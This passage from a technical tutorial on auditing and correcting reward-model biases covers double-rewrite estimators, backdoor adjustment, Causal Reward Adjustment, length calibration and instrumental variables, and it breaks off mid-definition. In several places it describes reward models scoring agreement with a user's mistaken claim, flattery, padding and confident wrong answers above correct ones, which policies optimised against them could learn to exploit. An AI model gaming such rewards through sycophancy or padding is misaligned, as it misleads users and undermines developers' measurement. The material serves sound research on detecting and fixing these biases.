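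Researchers can use questions with known answers to test a reward model without relying on people or a judge. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All five of their reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

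Human preference is not always the right standard. If annotators' labels are biased toward the attribute, a reward model can have zero measured excess over human preference and still reward the attribute more than the designer wants.

### Why average scores mislead

The easiest measurement takes a set of scored responses and subtracts the average score of the short ones from that of the long ones. In symbols, this naive method estimates

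$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{long}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{short}]$$

Suppose a reward model scores answers from the strong and weak generators in the previous section, giving every good answer one point and every bad answer zero, whatever its length. The long answers would average 0.62 and the short ones 0.38, because most of the long answers come from the strong generator. The naive estimate of length's effect would be 0.24, but the true effect is zero. The confounding is in the audit data, so the estimate would be wrong even for a flawless reward model.

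Comparing responses to different prompts adds another error, because the arbitrary prompt-only shift $b(x)$ can look like a reward for length.

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this shift. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistaken claim and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This comparison helps predict what a policy will learn, because their amplification rule depends on how agreement and reward vary together among the policy's own responses. It does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the corrections might also be longer or more hesitant. A developer who wants to repair the reward model needs to know which of these attributes it responds to.

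### Rewriting each response twice

No dataset contains a second copy of each response that differs only in the attribute, so these copies have to be written. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them, then corrects for the other changes the model makes. The procedure starts from prompts and responses, with a label for whether each response has the attribute, and runs as follows.

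1. Choose the effect to estimate. The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all responses. The effect on the treated (ATT) covers those that already have the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) covers those that lack it. To learn what a policy could gain by padding its short answers, for example, an auditor needs the ATU.
2. Have the language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else. $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ denotes the response $y$ after a rewrite that sets the attribute to $w$.
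3. Have it rewrite the result to restore the attribute's original value.
4. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, using only the two rewrites, and average the differences.

For a response that starts with the attribute, the difference is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for one that starts without it,

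$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

The average of $\delta$ over the responses that originally had the attribute estimates the ATT, and the average over the rest estimates the ATU. The mean of these two averages, weighted by the number of responses in each group, estimates the ATE.

A simpler single-rewrite estimator skips step 3 and compares the rewrite with the original. Its weakness is that language models tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with a trivial attribute, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel.

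| Original review | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The misspelt review began "It wsa great to see". The rewriter changed the opening to "Great to see" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score by two points. The single-rewrite estimator counts those two points as the effect of the first letter. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

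In the other review, the rewriter changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The unrequested change from girlfriend to ex-girlfriend appears in both rewrites, so it does not distort the comparison between them. Over these two reviews, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE is −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.05.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions, the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average and their error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They divide a response into the attribute $W$, features $Z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as topic), and features $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling).

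The first assumption is that the changes to $\xi$ do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter may fix typos, as long as it does so equally often when adding the attribute and when removing it. The other assumption is that the score is a sum, $r = f(x,W,Z) + g(x,\xi)$, so that features like spelling contribute the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

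$$\big[f(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}\,g(x,\xi)\big] - \big[f(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}\,g(x,\xi)\big] = f(x,1,Z) - f(x,0,Z)$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone.

When the changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, they remain in the estimate. In one of the paper's sentiment rewrites, an answer about what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do became, in its negative version, an answer about what the degree is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The double-rewrite effect of 0.070 therefore combines the effect of a negative tone with the effect of contradicting the original claim.

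Estimates of the effect of length can have the same problem. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. If a rewriter adds a fact that raises the score by 0.3 points whenever it lengthens an answer, and removes such a fact whenever it shortens one, the estimate for length will be 0.3 points too high. Rewriting twice doesn't correct this, because the longer version always contains the fact.

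If the score is not a sum of separate effects, the estimate can still be meaningful, but it applies to the rewritten text rather than the original responses. Suppose flattery adds one point to the score of a clumsy response and 0.2 to that of a polished one, and the rewriter polishes everything. The double-rewrite estimate will be 0.2 even if every original response was clumsy. This matters less when the policy being trained writes much like the rewriter.

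### Tests with a known answer

The typo example comes from a larger experiment. Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelt words in reviews whose first letter was a vowel and scored the reviews with FsfairX, a public reward model based on Llama 3. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, so they expected an effect near zero at every level of typos. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

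In another experiment they treated DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, as the reward model and estimated the effect of length, which again should be close to zero. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. The samples ranged from one in which half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long to one in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not.

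They also tested helpfulness, an attribute that should have a real effect, using 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset and the ArmoRM reward model. As they strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the sample, the naive estimate rose, although the reward model had not changed. The two rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

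These tests favour the method because rewriters make the error of correcting typos whichever way they change the attribute, as the theory requires, and a sentiment classifier should mostly ignore any facts a rewriter adds while lengthening a review. The experiments therefore show that rewriting twice removes the errors it was meant to remove, but they provide less assurance about attributes such as length in a reward model that also responds to content.

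### Length effects in deployed reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the naive and double-rewrite estimators to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

The paper prints eight length rewrites from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, that illustrate how this happens. One original is a hasty, uncapitalised note on the history of shooting games. ArmoRM's score for it rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when the rewriter lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when the rewriter shortened it again, so most of the gain did not come from length. Across the eight texts, the naive estimate is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. Eight texts are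 far too few to measure a reward model, but in this sample a single rewrite was no better than the naive method.

A developer using naive estimates could also overstate the benefit of a repair and miss its side effects. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to address several reported biases of FsfairX, including length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the new model reduced the length bias by less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

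The stronger claim, that length bias is mainly an artefact, does not hold for every reward model. Fein and colleagues found significant effects of length in all five reward models they tested, with correctness held fixed, although some models penalised length. Their test uses the single-rewrite design, comparing original answers with lengthened ones. If the rewriter, Llama-3.1-8B, made mistakes while lengthening an answer, a good reward model should lower the answer's score, and the test would count this as a penalty on length. A second rewrite would help separate penalties for mistakes from penalties for length.

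Cost is no reason to leave it out. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews with GPT-4o.

### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double-rewrite procedure to build the edited pairs described in the previous section. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset. Paid annotators supplied the human choices, except on the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves. Many of those pairs required expert knowledge.

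The reward models' strongest preference was for lists. They preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, so the error was small. The error was much larger for jargon, even though the reward models were close to indifferent to it. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%, an excess of 26.6 percentage points. For length, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%, an excess of 26.4 points.

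The length result also qualifies the conclusion of Reber and colleagues. A reward model can respond only weakly to padding and still score it incorrectly, because people prefer the shorter answer. An audit that measured only the score would treat a length effect of zero as the target, but for this kind of padding the effect should be negative.

With 100 pairs per attribute, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so excesses of 26 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The verdicts on individual pairs are less reliable. For length, all three annotators agreed on only about one pair in six, based on an agreement score of 71.9% where a two-to-one vote counts as 67%.

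People and reward models can also favor an attribute at similar rates while disagreeing on individual pairs. They chose the flattering version about equally often, but the reward models' choice differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. If both had chosen at random on every pair, they would have differed on 50%. The average across all five attributes was 39.4%. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes, but an audit should report it alongside the difference between how often people and reward models favor the attribute.

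### Checking the rewrites

Work in 2026 has focused on the quality of the rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, divides the difference between two versions of a response into four parts: the intended change in the attribute, accidental changes to quality, other unintended changes, and noise in the judge. Collecting more pairs averages out the noise, and a second rewrite can cancel the unintended changes that occur in both directions. Neither step removes an accidental change to quality that occurs in only one direction, so someone has to check the pairs for it.

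*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds an attribute to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It counts the attribute as confirmed only if the score rises after the addition and falls after the removal. Of the attributes proposed for FsfairX by the version of the system that did best on this test, 65% passed the addition test, 59% passed the removal test and 48% passed both. Testing only additions would have accepted about a third more attributes. Requiring both guards against a rewriter that improves everything it edits, because it would pass the addition test but fail the removal test.

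It is incomplete because the test starts from a low-scoring and a high-scoring response. Any rewrite that replaces unusual wording with average wording will tend to raise the low score and lower the high one, even if the attribute has no effect. Comparing two rewrites of each response, as in RATE, would remove this tendency.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy make two separate rewrites of each original, one with the attribute and one without it. Each version passes through the rewriter once, whereas in RATE one version passes through twice. This helps if each pass makes a text blander. However, if the original already has the attribute, the rewriter may leave one version almost untouched and revise the other heavily. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate component to capture the changes that all their rewrites share, so that these are not confused with changes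 in length or confidence.

Some attributes can be changed without a rewriter. A program can triple the spaces between words or append a statement of confidence while leaving everything else the same. Such tests still need controls. Fein and colleagues' DeBERTa model followed a user's wrong suggestion on 63% of questions that it had otherwise ranked correctly, but when the user suggested the right answer, the model ranked it first only 60% of the time. A preference for agreeing with the user could explain the first figure but not the second. Adding any suggestion to the prompt seems to have disrupted this model's ranking, which would not have been visible from testing wrong suggestions alone.

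The choice of summary statistic can also mislead. *DynaCF* (2026) edits the style of the preferred response in a pair and records how much its reward lead over the rejected response changes, and whether it loses that lead. Recording lost leads is useful because a half-point change reverses a narrow lead but not a wide one. The size of each change is taken as an absolute value, so this measure does not distinguish a bonus from a penalty, and random errors in the rewrites add up instead of cancelling. The method also assigns zero sensitivity to pairs without a valid edit, which an audit should report as untested.

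A single average can also hide variation. In an earlier example, lists raised the score on how-to requests but not on a broad mixture of prompts. The effect of length also depends on how long the response already is. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Classifying responses only as long or short would miss this.

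### The order of an audit

1. Choose the attribute, the prompts and the standard. Use responses like those the policy will produce, and decide whether human preference or correctness will define the right answer.
2. Use correlations within prompts to find candidates, but not to judge them. After searching through many attributes, confirm the results on new prompts. Of the 17 candidates that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy took to a final test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.
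3. Read a small batch of rewrites before paying for the rest. Reber and colleagues found that their rewriter sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. When they asked for negative sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Check that facts and correct answers survive in both directions.
4. Rewrite every response twice, score the two rewrites, and report the effects of adding and removing the attribute separately. Repeat part of the audit with a different rewriter.
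5. Run the same procedure on an attribute that should not matter, such as the first letter. If the estimate is far from zero, investigate the rewrites before interpreting the other results.
6. Show the same pairs to people and subtract their preference from the reward model's. About 100 pairs give a margin of error of 10 points for each rate, and about 400 give 5 points.
7. Break the results down by type of prompt and, for length, by starting length. Keep these pairs out of any later training, so that they can test the corrected reward model. A good result covers only responses like the ones in the audit, and a policy optimised against the reward model may produce others.

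## Adjusting rewards for a measured confounder

Backdoor adjustment is the natural correction when a shortcut comes from a common cause that the developer has recorded, such as the generator of each response or the user's aim. The adjustment formula gives a causal effect only under three assumptions, and several published corrections for reward models violate at least one of them.

### The backdoor formula

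Take a treatment $T$, an outcome $Y$ and a set of recorded variables $Z$. The set satisfies the backdoor criterion if $T$ affects nothing in $Z$ and if comparing cases with equal values of $Z$ blocks every backdoor path between $T$ and $Y$. The average outcome under intervention is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=t)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t, Z=z]\, P(Z=z)$$

The ordinary average $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t]$ has the same form, but its weights are $P(Z=z \mid T=t)$, the distribution of the confounder among the cases that received treatment $t$. In the earlier tutoring example, 80% of tutored pupils came from richer families, so their observed average was 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71. Half of all pupils come from richer families, so the adjusted average is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 55 = 65. The same calculation for untutored pupils gives 60, so the true effect of tutoring is five points.

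The requirement that $T$ affects nothing in $Z$ rules out mediators, such as how much a pupil practises. It also rules out variables that both $T$ and $Y$ influence, such as admission to the summer school, because holding them fixed creates a new association between $T$ and $Y$. A developer therefore can't safely adjust for every recorded variable.

The derivation shows where the assumptions enter. With $Y(t)$ for the potential outcome under treatment $t$,

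$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y(t) \mid Z=z]P(Z=z) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y(t) \mid T=t, Z=z]P(Z=z) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t, Z=z]P(Z=z)$$

The first equality only splits the average into groups. The next needs *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that within a group, the cases that received the treatment have the same potential outcomes, on average, as those that did not. The last needs *consistency*, which means that the outcome of a case that received treatment $t$ is its $Y(t)$. *Overlap* ensures that every group contains some cases with $T=t$; without them, the group's average would be undefined.

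Consistency fails easily with text. If "long" covers both padded answers and answers with a worked example, then $Y(\text{long})$ is not one outcome, and the estimate mixes the two kinds in whatever proportion the data contain. An estimate from a generator that pads would be a poor guide to the effect of length in one that adds examples. Unmeasured confounding cannot be detected from data that lack the confounder, however much data there is. Overlap is the easiest assumption to check, because a developer can count the cases in each group.

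### Overlap of attributes and overlap of texts

For text, the data need to contain every relevant combination of attributes for each kind of user, but not every exact response. Any text with a given combination will do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this weaker condition latent overlap.

Covering every combination of attributes still requires a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations for one response and more than a million for a pair. A reward that adds up a separate contribution from each attribute needs far less data, because the weights can be determined as long as no attribute is an exact linear combination of the others. But it relies on the assumption of additivity for combinations missing from the data, and that assumption may be wrong. For example, readers might welcome technical terms in a detailed answer and dislike them in a short one.

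The problem changes when the treatment is a single attribute and the developer wants to adjust for everything else in the text. Gui and Veitch ask in *Mitigating Overlap Violations in Causal Inference with Text Data* how an email's politeness affects the time until a reply. Topic and other aspects of the email could affect both its tone and the reply, and nobody knows in advance which aspects matter. A developer could adjust for the entire text to avoid missing any, but overlap would then fail for every email. The text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the full text is always zero or one.

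Their fuller paper, *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022), explains why overlap may only appear to fail. Adjustment needs only the confounding parts of the text. Two people can write equally formal messages about the same late invoice, one polite and the other rude, so overlap holds given topic and formality even though it fails given every word. The proposed remedy is to learn a representation of the text that keeps the information relevant to confounding and discards what only reveals the treatment.

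The violation is real if the confounding parts themselves determine the treatment, for instance if every complaint is rude. A learned representation can also fail unnoticed, by dropping a confounder or by keeping so much information that it still reveals the treatment. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* offers measures for both problems. In tests where the true effect was known, its measure of robustness to omitted variables closely tracked how well an estimator recovered that effect, and its measure of overlap helped explain the errors.

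A developer studying how response length affects a reward model's scores can adjust for the generator, the type of prompt and the topic. Adjusting for the full response would hold length constant, leaving no effect to measure. The developer must decide whether more detail causes greater length or greater length allows more detail before adjusting for the amount of detail.

### Causal Reward Adjustment, step by step

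Causal Reward Adjustment (CRA) is the most literal use of the backdoor formula on a reward model. Song and colleagues designed it for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. These models sometimes give high scores to wrong steps. In one example, the reward model gave 0.973 to a step that requires $x$ to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Such high-scoring mistakes appeared in 49.5% of the error cases in their experiments.

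CRA leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and works on its internal activations.

1. Language models write about 18,000 solutions, with more than 190,000 steps, to problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. For each layer of the reward model, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the layer's activations $h$ as a longer list of features $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ and reconstructs them as $\hat h = W_d z$. Training penalises active features, in the hope that each one will stand for something recognisable.
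2. The researchers label a step 1 if it is mathematically wrong but has a high score, and 0 otherwise.
3. For each feature $j$, they run a t-test, which subtracts the feature's mean activation in the second group from its mean in the first and divides the difference by its standard error. Features for which the result, $t_j$, is above 4 or below −4 count as confounders.
4. They sort the activations of a chosen feature into bins. The share of steps in each bin serves as $P(Z=z)$.
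5. To score a new step, they set the feature to the midpoint of each bin in turn, decode the result back into the layer, and let the reward model finish its calculation. The adjusted score is the average of these outputs, weighted by the shares from the previous stage.

Suppose that a binary feature occurs in 20% of steps, and that the reward model is used to choose between step A, which has the feature, and step B, which lacks it.

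| | Score with the feature | Score without it | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67 |
| Step B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74 |

Step A leads by 0.25 before the adjustment and trails by 0.07 after it. The new order depends on how common the feature is, because the feature adds 0.35 to A's score and only 0.20 to B's. At a frequency of 50%, which Song and colleagues mention as a usual assumption before they turn to observed frequencies, B's lead shrinks to 0.025. Above two thirds, A leads again, although the correctness of neither step has changed. If the feature added the same amount to both scores, its frequency would cancel out, and fixing the feature at any single value would produce the same ranking as the adjustment.

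Song and colleagues tested CRA with two reward models and three language models that wrote the solutions. The search kept the four best partial solutions at each stage. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, and it improved in all twelve comparisons. In one example, a wrong step confused a triangle's area with its perimeter. CRA lowered the step's score from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search found the correct answer instead.

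CRA's gains are useful but modest relative to the problem. If high-scoring mistakes made up half of the errors on MATH, they would account for about 21 percentage points, and CRA recovered 2.9 of them. Switching to a better reward model helped more than the adjustment did. On MATH, CRA raised average accuracy with the older Math-Shepherd reward model from 55.1% to 58.6%, whereas using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM without CRA gave 59.5%.

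As a control, Song and colleagues applied the same procedure to randomly chosen features, and scores barely changed. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of high-scoring mistakes by about 0.04 on average and left the scores of other steps almost unchanged, so the selected features do influence the scores of wrong steps. Most features of a large network probably have little effect on any given output, so a stricter control would have used random features that were as active as the selected ones and influenced the score as strongly.

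### Does CRA adjust for a confounder?

The improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on the causal account, which has serious problems. As argued earlier, features of a text cannot confound the effect of that text, because fixing the text fixes them too. Gui and Veitch's remedy doesn't help here because it separates one attribute from the rest of the text, whereas the treatment in Song and colleagues' graph is the whole reasoning path.

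CRA avoids the need for the missing data by editing activations, which changes the quantity it estimates. In the backdoor formula, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z=z]$ is the average correctness label for reasoning $X$ among cases where the confounder has value $z$. CRA replaces this average with the reward model's output after an edit. No annotator has labelled the edited step, and the edited activations may not correspond to any possible text. The result is useful for understanding how this reward model responds to an internal change, but it adds no information about the labels. If biased labels had trained the model to reward both stock phrases and a confident tone, averaging over a feature for stock phrases would not remove the bonus for confidence.

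A related weakness is that the t-test selects any feature associated with high-scoring mistakes, whatever the reason. The researchers defined the group by score, so any feature that raises scores will tend to be more common there. A feature that responds to nested square roots might pass only because hard problems contain more of them and also produce more mistakes. The test also ignores the sign of $t_j$. A feature that tracks valid algebra should be less active in wrong steps, so its $t_j$ would be large and negative. CRA would then average away some of the reward model's evidence of correctness.

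A real confounder would have to influence both the steps and their labels by separate routes. Song and colleagues suggest annotators' tastes, but Math-Shepherd's training labels came from an automatic procedure that judged each step by whether a language model could continue from it to the correct answer. Problem difficulty is a more plausible confounder here. Easy problems tend to have short, routine steps, and a language model may solve them even after a flawed step, so routine phrasing would correlate with good labels. A developer could adjust for difficulty by comparing steps within the same problem, without examining the reward model's internals.

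CRA is better understood as a way of making a score less sensitive to chosen internal features. Shinoda and colleagues fix certain neurons at set values for the same purpose, without making any claim about confounders. CRA then needs a different justification, which is to show that the chosen features are irrelevant to correctness. Giving a wrong step a low score is no improvement if correct steps lose the same evidence.

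### Users' aims as the confounder

Backdoor adjustment is best suited to confounders that are facts about people and precede any text. For example, a user's aim influences the prompt they write and, separately, which response they prefer. The text does not determine this aim, and a developer can record it by asking the user.

Suppose the preference data for a medical assistant contains 1,000 comparisons between a technical answer and a plain one, half on specialist topics and half on everyday ones. Clinicians supply 90% of the comparisons on specialist topics and 10% of those on everyday topics, and patients supply the rest. Whatever the topic, clinicians prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and patients 30%.

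The technical answer wins 75% of the comparisons on specialist topics (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30) and 35% of those on everyday topics. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that specialist questions call for technical language. The backdoor formula weights each kind of user by its overall share, one half, which gives 55% for both topics, so the 40-point difference came entirely from the mix of users asking about each topic.

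Whether 55% is the better figure depends on how people will use the assistant. If nine in ten specialist questions keep coming from clinicians, the unadjusted 75% is the correct prediction of what users will prefer, and adjusting would make the assistant worse for most of them. The adjusted 55% becomes relevant when the link between user and topic changes, for example when a hospital opens the assistant to patients who ask about their own rare diseases. Even then, 55% is an average that describes neither group, so a developer who can identify the user's aim $c$ at the time of use should instead train a reward $r(x,y,c)$ that scores answers differently for clinicians and patients.

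Both versions need data on the unusual combinations. In the example, the estimate for patients with specialist questions is based on 50 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If clinicians asked 99% of the specialist questions, only five comparisons from patients would remain, and the margin would grow to about 40 points. If clinicians asked all of them, there would be no patient comparisons for the formula to average.

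Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this last situation on HH-RLHF, a dataset that covers two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. They tied the user's objective to the type of prompt, then tested reward models on "inconsistent" examples, which paired the objective with the other type of prompt. Without overlap, the training data recorded no preferences for such pairings, and accuracy on these examples stayed below 55% for all three architectures, when guessing would give 50%.

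Weak overlap did less damage in the experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following, where the training correlation went no higher than 0.9 and accuracy on test pairs with the opposite correlation fell by about seven points. In both experiments, the reward models would have looked much better on test data that resembled the training data. Gaps in overlap are much harder to fix after training, so a developer who plans to adjust for users' aims should arrange the overlap while collecting the data, by having some patients judge answers to specialist questions and some clinicians judge answers to everyday ones.

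### Statistical corrections for length

Two other methods remove the association between length and reward without using a causal graph. Like backdoor adjustment, they estimate a relation from data and then subtract or suppress it, but they don't adjust for any cause of length.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length $\ell$:

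$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y))$$

To estimate the bias at a given length, they take the scores of responses of similar length and fit a short line through them, giving closer lengths more weight and outliers less. Joining these local fits produces a curve $\hat b(\ell)$. The corrected lead of one response over another is

$$\hat\Delta(y_1,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat b(\ell(y_1)) - \hat b(\ell(y_2))\big]$$

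The method needs no labels or retraining, and processes 300,000 scored responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

The curve measures bias only if responses of different lengths are equally good on average in the data. Confounding by the generator breaks this assumption. In the two-generator example, even a faultless reward model scores long answers 0.24 points higher on average. Calibration would make that model penalise length, scoring long answers 0.24 points below short ones of equal quality.

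A developer who knows the generators can avoid this by applying the backdoor formula to the curve, fitting it within each generator and then averaging over generators, $\hat b(\ell) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell, z]P(z)$. In the example, the curve becomes flat, so calibration changes nothing. Double machine learning, which Frauen and colleagues recommend when there are many possible confounders, is similar. It predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the confounders, then relates the residuals. Post-hoc calibration instead predicts the outcome from the treatment and subtracts the prediction, including any part that reflects a real benefit.

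Still, the results on common benchmarks are good. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, rose by 3.11 points, but this gain is for a variant that first subtracts 0.001 points per character. The largest loss among the calibrated models was about one point.

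Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained policies on these pairs. In one configuration with Llama 3 8B, the policy's win rate rose from 41.0% with the original scores to 50.5% with the calibrated ones. It reached 48.4% with the flat penalty per character, so most of the gain didn't require a fitted curve. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the benchmark statistically corrected its judgments for length. Like calibration, that correction treats the influence of length as bias to remove, so human ratings would have been more convincing. These results don't settle whether calibration holds up under best-of-$N$ selection.

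Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that sees only the length of a response and learns to produce values that correlate with the reward as strongly as possible. In the final stage, the reward model trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty on its correlation with the small network's output:

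$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r_{\text{length}})\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\rho$ is the correlation. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the small one can detect any remaining dependence on length. The small network can also fit a curve, which suits a bias that levels off as responses get longer.

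| Accuracy on held-out preferences | All pairs | Longer response won | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The labels define the last two groups, as they did for Bu and colleagues' error rates, so the overall accuracy is more informative, and it hardly changed. The reward models thus stopped using length, a useful predictor (the longer response won in 58% of the pairs), and compensated with something else, possibly a better assessment of the content.

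Best-of-8 selection provides stronger evidence. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 148 to 125 tokens, yet their win rate, judged by GPT-4 and not corrected for length, rose from 73.8% to 76.4%. GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, so its length bias is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Zero correlation between reward and length is still an arbitrary target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them. If better generators also write longer responses, an accurate reward must correlate with length. Both methods are safest when short and long responses in the fitting data are about equally good. A developer can check this on a sample with human ratings before applying either method.

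### When nobody recorded the confounder

Many preference datasets don't record who wrote the prompt, what they wanted or which model produced each response. Frauen and colleagues suggest addressing hidden confounding in preference data with instrumental variables or with methods for working out how much a hidden cause could matter.

A simple sensitivity analysis takes one multiplication. Suppose approval is still 10 points higher for long answers than for short ones after every available adjustment. If some unrecorded trait is 30 percentage points more common among long answers and raises approval by 20 points regardless of length, it contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6 points to the gap. To explain all 10 points, a trait would have to be, for example, 40 percentage points more common and raise approval by 25 points. The developer can then judge whether any such trait is plausible. Expertise might be,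 but the time of day of the vote probably isn't.

An instrumental variable is a source of variation that changes the treatment, shares no cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a developer adds "answer at length" to a random half of the prompts before the generator sees them, and annotators judge the answers without seeing the instruction. If long answers rise from 30% to 70% of the total and approval from 56% to 60%, then with $V$ for the instruction,

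$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid V=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid V=0]}{\mathbb{E}[T \mid V=1] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid V=0]} = \frac{0.60 - 0.56}{0.70 - 0.30} = 0.10$$

The estimated effect of length is 10 points. Randomisation removes confounding from variables that nobody measured, because a coin toss is unrelated to the prompt's difficulty or the annotator's taste. If the effect differs between answers, the ratio gives the effect only for those whose length the instruction changed, provided that it made no answer shorter. The instrument also has to be strong. If the share of long answers had risen by only four points, an error of one point in the approval rates would have shifted the estimate by 25 points.

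The instruction must affect approval only through length, and this condition is difficult to meet. A generator told to answer at length may add facts and examples as well as words, and the 10 points would then include the value of those facts and examples. One-attribute rewrites are difficult for the same reason. Instruments for the prompt may be easier to find. If a website shows users randomly chosen sample questions, the samples could change which topics people ask about without changing what they like in an answer.

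Applications to alignment are still rare. Frauen and colleagues cite *Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia and colleagues, 2024), which uses instrumental variables to remove confounding biases while training a language model with reinforcement learning. For preference data, randomly assigning annotators and generators to prompts is usually simpler than looking for an instrument afterwards, and it directly removes the arrows from those causes.

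## Training a reward model to ignore an attribute

Bias fitting penalises a reward model during training whenever its scores correlate with length. Other methods also change the training loss to make the model ignore an attribute. When the attribute and the label are correlated in the data, all these methods need a definition of "ignore". It could mean that the scores are unrelated to the attribute across the whole dataset, or only among responses with the same label. The right definition depends on how the data arose, and the wrong one penalises a reward model that already ignores the attribute.

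### Counterfactual invariance

Write $A$ for the attribute and $X(a)$ for the text (prompt and response together) as it would have been if the attribute had taken the value $a$. A reward model $r$ is counterfactually invariant to $A$ if
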